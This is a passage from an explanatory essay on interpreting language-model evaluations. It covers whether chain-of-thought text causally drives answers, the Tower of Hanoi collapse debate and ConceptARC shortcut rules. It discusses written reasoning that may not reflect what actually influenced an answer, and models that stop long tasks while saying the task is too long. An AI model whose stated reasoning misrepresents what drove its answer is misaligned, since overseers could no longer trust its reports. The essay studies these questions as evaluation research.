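They slightly altered the numbers in a step, cut off the text right after it and made the model answer immediately. They then compared how much probability the model gave to its original answer with the normal step and with the altered one. A step might seem unimportant only because earlier steps contain the same information, so they repeated the comparison with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects. With invented numbers, one step might give:

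| | Probability of the original answer, normal step | Same, altered step | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps unchanged | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score for this step is $(0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21$. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is very low, with a cut-off of 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they found that nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35 per cent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like the model checking its own work. In one example, the researchers altered earlier numbers, and the model gave the wrong answer despite a correct check.

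The method probably underestimates early steps. If the first step of a long solution gives the price of a ticket as 12 euros, the model may be unable to predict the final answer whether the price is 12 or 13. The score would then be close to zero even if every later step depended on the price. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which could be due to this underestimation or to later steps mattering more.

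They had a second kind of evidence, however. When they deleted the half of the steps with the lowest scores and asked the model to answer from the rest, its accuracy stayed nearly the same. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. They also trained a smaller model on shortened texts, and its own texts on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. Much of the text therefore seems dispensable once the rest is there, but some of the deleted steps may have helped the model write the ones that remained.

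The same limitation applies to *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), which reports tests on eight model configurations and three sets of problems. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought hardly changed accuracy. Shuffling the individual words reduced it greatly, but shuffling blocks of three consecutive words instead avoided much of that loss. A model reading a finished text apparently uses phrases and results from it without needing the argument in order, though it could still have needed that order while writing the text.

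### Text about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, a task where a program can check every written step. Each model had about 380 million connection weights.

The training examples came from A\*, a standard search method. A\* scores each cell it considers by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps still needed, which is the number of rows plus columns between the cell and the goal. A cell 7 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, gets a score of 12. A\* explores the cell with the lowest score next. In each training example, the researchers put a trace of the search, which lists the cells considered and explored, between the maze and the correct path.

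They trained one model on mazes and paths alone, and another on mazes, correct traces and paths. For a third model, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each one described a search through a different maze. They used 500,000 mazes for each model and tested all three on new mazes of the same kind, and on cave-like mazes that they had never seen:

| Training examples | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Share of correct paths with a valid trace, same kind of maze |
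|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The model trained on swapped traces wrote invalid traces, but found slightly more correct paths than the model trained on correct traces. Its traces clearly helped, but they didn't describe a search that could have led to the answer. When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell, so Valmeekam and colleagues think a consistent pattern matters more than the meaning of the traces.

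Models trained on correct traces still produced invalid ones. In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, only 51.8 per cent of the correct paths for the hardest mazes followed a valid trace. This standard is strict, because a trace for such a maze lists hundreds of operations and a single mistake makes it invalid. Further training that rewarded only correct paths had a clearer effect. One model's share of correct paths rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

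The swapped traces show that text can help without being relevant, but not that the model trained on correct traces ignored their meaning. A model trained only on irrelevant traces has to learn to find paths without using their content, while a model trained on correct traces may have learned to use theirs, so their similar scores could come from different mechanisms. A better test would be to change a cell in the correct traces and check whether the path changes.

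In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a model's intermediate text is there to help the model, much like useful words added to a prompt, and that researchers shouldn't expect it to explain anything to readers. This fits Kambhampati's idea that models perform approximate retrieval. They accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning but think this could be accidental.

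They also point out that readable text can mislead people. In one of their group's experiments, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's intermediate text or a summary of it. DeepSeek retrained an early version of R1, which mixed English and Chinese, to write more readable text, and the model's accuracy fell. These findings are good reasons to check the answer instead of trusting the text, but they don't show whether the text causes the answer. That may depend on the problem.

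### Problems that a model can't solve without writing

In 2024, researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought on some tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains that the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so even a meaningless token gives it more computation.

But dots can't replace every kind of text. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a model has to follow it through 200 swaps. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can work out the next position from the last one it wrote. A dot is the same wherever the ball is, so it can't record the position. Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that depend on each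 other.

This is the main argument that a chain of thought can help produce the answer. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the model can do internally, the text has to carry some of the results. However, it is hard to be sure that a problem needs that many steps. A model could combine the 200 swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, in only eight rounds. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular model can answer without writing out its steps.

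The swapped mazes show that even this isn't enough. The small model found 10 per cent of the paths when it was trained without traces. The model trained with swapped traces found 83 per cent, although the traces it wrote were about other mazes, so the improvement doesn't show that the traces carried the search. To show that the meaning of the text matters, researchers also need to change the text and see the answer change with it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used both the difficulty of the task and altered steps to identify cases where a model relies on its text. It cautions that such a model may also rely on calculations that it doesn't write down.

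*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how likely a model is to solve a problem when it continues from an unfinished chain of thought. Weaker models could do better when they continued from part of a stronger model's text. The extra computation from writing more tokens doesn't easily explain this, because the weaker model can write as many tokens of its own. The stronger model's text must have contained something useful, such as a correct intermediate step. Models also did much worse without their highest-scoring steps, which suggests that the content of those steps matters.

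On some hard problems, a model's written reasoning probably does cause its answer, with the model using the intermediate results it writes down. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence in roughly the same way as thinking aloud. It can show which results the model had reached, but not necessarily how it reached them or what else influenced it. For example, a model could write out a long calculation but have chosen the method because a hint in the prompt suggested the answer.

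Outsiders often can't test any of this, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the original chains of thought of their main models. For the proof of the unit distance problem, two human experts used another OpenAI model to write the published summary. A summary written afterwards is more like the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson studied than like thinking aloud. A hint missing from the summary may still have been mentioned in the original text. Changing a step in the summary can't show whether the answer depended on that step, because the model didn't read the summary before answering. Independent researchers who want to edit a model's reasoning therefore mostly work with open models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Kimi, and can't be sure that their results apply to the strongest models.

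## What failure on the Tower of Hanoi shows about a model

Wrong answers can be as hard to interpret as written reasoning. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve a puzzle at one size but failed almost completely when it got slightly larger. The researchers took this as evidence about how the models work. Critics replied that the failures came mostly from how Apple ran the test.

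### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

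In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, people or blocks without changing the rules.

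They mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared each with a counterpart that answers without a long chain of thought. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

On the easiest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, and both kinds failed on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the collapse, even though the models had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. When the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt,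 accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, did not benefit from being given explicit algorithms, and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They suspected that the models depend on solution patterns from their training data. As a claim about mechanism, this means the models don't carry out a procedure that works for any number of disks.

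### What a small slip rate would do

A model that does follow a general procedure can fail in much the same way if it sometimes makes a slip. Suppose it gets each move right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The probability of a perfect list is then $p^{2^n-1}$:

| Disks | Moves | 99.99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
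| 8 | 255 | 97% | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 90% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 44% | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 4% | practically zero | practically zero |

In the third column, the model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing without getting worse at any single move. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of getting every move right.

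One of Apple's results fits this well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so that success rate corresponds to a slip on about 0.67 per cent of moves. At that rate, the model would solve only 3 per cent of the puzzles with nine disks and could easily fail all 25 attempts.

Slips would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. A model that already knows the procedure learns nothing from seeing it again, and slips as often as before. To check whether the models had memorised the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping and got the same result. But the algorithm they supplied there only told the model to try the possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

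They also tested whether unlucky token choices could explain the collapse. Software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. When they made R1 always use its most probable token, it already collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not slips in general, because the most probable token can be wrong.

### Where a constant slip rate fails

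If a model gets 1 move in 100 wrong, its first mistake should come after about 100 moves on average, whether the puzzle has 10 disks or 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If these figures are averages over about 25 attempts, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Moving 12 disks to the third peg starts with moving 11 to the second, which starts with moving 10 to the third. The shortest solution for 12 disks therefore begins with the same 1,023 moves as the whole solution for 10. A model following the standard procedure should do equally well on those moves in both puzzles. The difference seems to be Apple's best evidence that something other than random slips was going wrong, although it doesn't show what.

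The failures on River Crossing are also hard to explain this way. With three pairs, the shortest solution has 11 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around the fourth move. In one chain of thought about a puzzle with only two pairs, Claude rejected several legal moves as illegal and then accepted an illegal one. That looks more like trouble applying the rule than an occasional slip.

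A constant slip rate also can't explain why Claude was almost perfect with five disks. If it got 1 move in 100 wrong, it would have solved only 73 per cent of those puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found a similar problem with constant rates. They asked Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a solution with 10 disks, and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. The prompt gave a rule for which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Even with this rule, accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew.

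Across their tasks, a formula with a constant, independent slip rate fitted badly. They proposed that small errors build up in the model's attention, the operation that lets it use earlier tokens, and that it writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level $r$ and the number of directions $q$ in which an answer can go wrong. If $q$ is 2, the accuracy is

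$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r$ set to 1/40,000 as an example, and a constant slip rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 200 moves, the two accounts predict:

| Moves | Constant slip rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 100% |
| 100 | 80% | 98% |
| 200 | 63% | 63% |
| 400 | 40% | 22% |
| 800 | 16% | 6% |

The second account fits a model that is nearly perfect on short lists and then fails quickly as they get longer. Raju and Netrapalli took their formula's good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. But they fitted only accuracies, and a version of the formula with independent errors fitted about as well as one in which errors reinforce each other. So the fits don't show how the errors combine, let alone whether they start in the attention mechanism. The account also doesn't explain why Claude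 went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10, since about as much error should have built up after 50 moves of either puzzle.

Neither account predicts that the chain of thought should get shorter on harder puzzles.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and complete lists

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that the paper was a joke that many people took seriously, but its arguments still deserve checking.

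One objection was that the models reached their output limit. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The objection is right for puzzles with more than 12 disks, and Apple dropped those from the revised paper. But listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse in accuracy at that size. Lawsen accepted this and argued that the models were stopping early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

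In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail by giving up. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to separate failures where the model said the task was too long from failures where it tried and got it wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, the two models Apple had studied most closely. The share was much lower for some others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.7 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.1 per cent). When they trained a model on correct solutions that didn't include remarks about the task being too long, it made such remarks less than half as often.

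This supports Lawsen's explanation for many failures and could account for the shorter chains of thought. But the panel relied on what the models wrote, and a model may write that a task is too long but stop for another reason. Giving up also can't explain an illegal move 100 moves into a list.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. It still failed from about eight disks, and it wrote less per request on puzzles that were too hard for it. They concluded that the failures came partly from output limits and partly from the model's cognitive limitations. But asking for a few moves at a time doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so a model that makes occasional mistakes would still fail at about the same number of disks. Such mistakes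 are a harder way to explain their other experiment, in which two copies of the model took turns. The pair began to struggle at only four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. If the boat holds three people, there is no solution for more than five pairs, and Apple had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. Apple later removed these puzzles, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on anyway. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It repeated a simple routine, in which two pairs row across and one pair rows back, until everyone was over. This never separates an actor from their agent, and it takes 197 crossings. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat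 for three, which has very few solutions. So a long solution is not necessarily hard to find, and the model can follow a simple routine for nearly 200 moves.

The remaining objection was to requiring a complete list of moves. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Apple replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model can follow the steps itself. That is fair, but the program is still good evidence that the models know the procedure, while the list tests whether they can carry it out without a mistake.

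### From a failed test to a missing ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, criticise the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Other factors, which they call auxiliary, can lower its score. One kind is an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires that isn't part of the ability.

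Their main example is Hu and Frank's 2024 comparison of two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One is to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The other is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often scored higher with the second method. A model can give grammatical sentences higher probabilities without being good at answering questions about grammar, so the first method can underestimate its sensitivity.

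Comparisons between models and people can mislead in a similar way. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Psychologists usually allow that a subject can do well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or do badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers allow almost entirely for the first possibility, looking for an unintended shortcut behind a good score but accepting a bad score as proof that the model lacks the ability.

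The charge fits Apple's original scoring of the impossible river crossings. It fits the revised paper less well, because Shojaee and colleagues did check whether output limits, random sampling or not knowing the algorithm could explain the collapse. The opposite mistake is to excuse any failure by naming some auxiliary factor, because then no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. A critic should at least show that performance improves when the factor is removed and the rest of the task stays the same.

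The two sides also disagree about which ability matters on the Tower of Hanoi. If it is finding a plan, writing out 1,023 moves without a mistake is an auxiliary demand, much like answering questions about grammar, but if it is exact computation, that is the ability itself. Apple drew conclusions about both abilities, and its evidence is much stronger for exact computation. Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

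A researcher can come closer to Hu and Frank's second method by giving a model one position at a time and asking only for the next move. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) did this in *LEAD*, and included the solution strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time at any step. If these errors are independent, a researcher can correct most of them by asking 11 times at each step and taking the majority answer, which would be wrong less than once in 10,000 steps. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with using a similar method to solve the puzzle over about a million moves, the number needed for 20 disks.

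Voting could hardly succeed if the model had no usable procedure for large puzzles, because most of the votes would be wrong. But in these experiments a separate program keeps track of the position and counts the votes, so the success is partly due to that program. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the model could have found the strategy itself.

In Checker Jumping, however, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour, and voting couldn't reliably correct those steps. With voting, it solved 16 per cent of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and none with 13. It usually chose a legal move but then left out a checker when it wrote the new position, which contained a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might fix this. If it did, part of the failure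 would have come from the notation.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the first two levels. At the fourth level, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. GPT-5 Pro collapsed there but did best on a set of logic problems, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the puzzle.

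They argue that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But they also give the formula for a model that gets each step right with probability $p$, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. We therefore can't use an abrupt failure to tell the two kinds of model apart.

In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, GPT-5.2 got some single steps of Checker Jumping wrong more than half the time when there were 15 checkers of each colour. It did much better when it predicted eight moves at a time and a program combined the overlapping predictions. With this help it solved 80 per cent of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves.

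Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The article doesn't explain the quirk or cite a test. Bubeck added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests he didn't have a published replication in mind. None of the experiments described here included GPT-5.5 or a later model, so they don't test his claim about those models.

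Bubeck could well be right that newer models get past the sizes where older ones failed. But a model that slips a hundred times less often can finish lists of moves about a hundred times longer, which on the Tower of Hanoi means fewer than seven extra disks. Kambhampati thinks that newer models can follow more steps because they have trained on more examples, and that most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm. A higher score alone would fit both views. A more informative test would forbid outside tools, record where each model makes its first mistake, and check whether it gets the first 1,023 moves right as often with 12 disks as with 10.

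## What correct answers to ConceptARC puzzles show about a model

In the early 1900s, many people in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, tell the time, recognise playing cards and identify composers. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans stopped tapping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Questioners gave this signal unintentionally, and Hans could still detect it when Pfungst tried to suppress it.

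A horse that calculates and a horse that reads faces give the same answers as long as the questioner is visible and knows the answer. Only the horse that reads faces should fail if the questioner is hidden or doesn't know the answer, so Pfungst could distinguish the two explanations by testing those conditions, but not by collecting more correct answers under the original ones.

Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, and proposes six principles for testing machines. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments like Pfungst's, vary the questions, look for the mechanism behind a score, separate competence from performance, and study failures and negative results. Mitchell thinks the control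 experiments are perhaps the most important of these and that AI researchers largely neglect them.

A single control may not settle the matter. In a 2007 experiment that Mitchell describes, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original paper's lead author replied that the second team had changed the scenes in other ways. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

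### Correct grids and stated rules

Mitchell's group looked for rival explanations of high scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure humanlike general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. At its high-effort setting, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88 per cent of one set of these puzzles, a result Chollet called a breakthrough.

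Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used a simpler set called ConceptARC. It has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, either as pictures or as text. In the text version, each grid was a block of digits, with 2 standing for red, 3 for green and so on. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people saw the coloured grids. The percentages of correct grids, with the models at medium effort, were:

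| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

The researchers counted a grid as correct only if every cell was right and the model used the requested format. Claude scored 60.2 per cent, but would have scored 72.5 per cent if they had accepted correct grids in other formats, so formatting accounted for part of the gap between Claude and o3.

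The models also had to state the rule they had found. The researchers called a rule "intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. This takes judgement, but when four of them classified the same 192 rules separately, any two agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average. For correct grids, with the models working from text and able to use Python, the percentages were:

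| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7 per cent of people's. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules, some of which were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were also unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91 per cent of the human rules that the researchers could classify were intended, but the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 20 percentage points.

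### The colour in the middle

One puzzle shows a line of colours, and the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude gave a different rule. It said to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This fitted the demonstrations and produced the correct grid. Some invented lines show how the two rules can agree:

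| Colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | yellow | yellow |
| red, green, grey | 2 3 5 | green | green |
| green, red, grey | 3 2 5 | red | green |

Someone who saw colours would be unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because green isn't larger than red. The digits were meant to be arbitrary labels for the colours, but their numerical order happened to match the positions in the demonstrations. A researcher who saw only Claude's correct grid would have concluded that it had the concept of a middle.

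In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid.

Beger and colleagues concluded that scores on the text version overstate how well the models grasp the intended concepts, and that scores on images understate it. Their tables make it possible to count how often o3 stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. Without Python, the results were:

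| o3, medium effort | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77% | 55% |
| Images | 6% | 30% |

When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 often found the rule but got the grid wrong. The models misjudged the size of grids, put objects slightly out of place and confused colours. Python helped o3 by letting it read the picture with image-processing software.

The conclusion about images seems safer than the one about text. A model is unlikely to state the intended rule by accident, so when it states that rule but produces the wrong grid, the error probably comes from trouble with seeing or drawing. The conclusion about text depends on whether the models used the rules they stated.

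### Whether the models used their stated rules

The models stated their rules in their answers, not in their chains of thought, and either can misdescribe how a model reached its grid. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule would produce the grid the model gave. When the puzzles were presented as text, the rule and grid matched in 98 per cent of o3's answers, 95 per cent of Gemini's and 92 per cent of Claude's.

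This check can't settle the question for many correct grids. With red, green and grey, both rules give green, so a model could pick the middle colour and then describe its choice in terms of digits. The wrong grids are more informative. On text, 52 per cent of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. The intended rule, applied properly, would have given the correct grid, so if a wrong grid is exactly what the unintended rule predicts, the model probably used that rule or something very close to it. So at least some of the stated shortcuts were real, though we can't tell from the wrong grids how many of the correct ones depended on shortcuts.

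The models also did not have a fixed strategy for each puzzle. When the researchers gave them 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases.

### Digits, symbols and unintended reasoning

People saw colours and the models saw digits, so the comparison may be unfair. People given blocks of digits might notice the order of the digits too, and Beger and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had used scores from the same text version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the stated rules count against that claim whatever people would do with digits. This is a fair reply to the claim, but it doesn't show that models are more prone to shortcuts than people. The digit format could also explain why the models' rules used words such as "cell" and "column"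 more often than people's, and "object" and "shape" less often.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.2 relied on the digits used in the original ARC puzzles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which have no obvious numerical order. In two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent and from 81 to 67 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it fell from about 23 to 15 per cent on average. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the digits during training and may also have used numerical shortcuts.

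Still, GPT-5.2 was about four-fifths as accurate on the original puzzles with symbols as it was with digits, so numerical order can't explain most of its success. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar symbols. A better control would keep the digits but assign them to different colours. If the model then failed a puzzle only when the digits were no longer in a convenient order, it would probably have been using that order.

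An unintended rule can also come from reasoning. To find Claude's rule for the line of colours, a solver has to count, sort and check the result against several examples. The demonstrations in any such puzzle fit more than one rule, and people prefer the rule about the middle partly because they notice space and objects before numbers. The unintended rules are therefore evidence that the models lacked or didn't use the human concept on those puzzles, but not that they weren't reasoning. Which rule a model uses still matters in practice, because someone who assumes that Claude has understood "middle" will be surprised when it picks green from green, red and grey.

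### Results on newer models

All three models in the main comparison date from 2025. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on 400 original ARC puzzles. Besides the usual task, each model had to write a program for the puzzle's rule, tell valid examples of the rule from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

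The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, the models passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the usual task, but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Each request also came in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may not have found the same one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least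 once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent of trials with the same kind of test given five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures on these puzzles.

*PotARCin* also reports that models contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. A low figure is expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Still, the results show that a correct grid doesn't reliably predict what else these models can do with a rule. They can't show whether people are more consistent, because the researchers didn't give people the five tests.

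In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three. The extra grids make it harder to succeed by coincidence, since a rule based on the order of the digits is unlikely to pick the right colour ten times. The eight open reasoning models they tested solved 54 per cent of the original puzzles on average but only 31 per cent of the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data, but the new ones could also be harder.

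The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the new grids. It got at least one grid right for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. It may often have found a rule that worked for only some of the grids. But a model that understood a rule could still slip on one of the ten grids, just as it could slip on one move in the Tower of Hanoi, so the 23 per cent is not a reliable measure of the share of rules it understood.

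Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read the demonstrations. In 73 per cent of comparisons, the activations were more similar for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, than for two that required different operations. Chance would give 50 per cent. For puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept, the figure was 64.5 per cent. Matching the puzzles on visual features such as grid size and colours hardly reduced the figure for operations.

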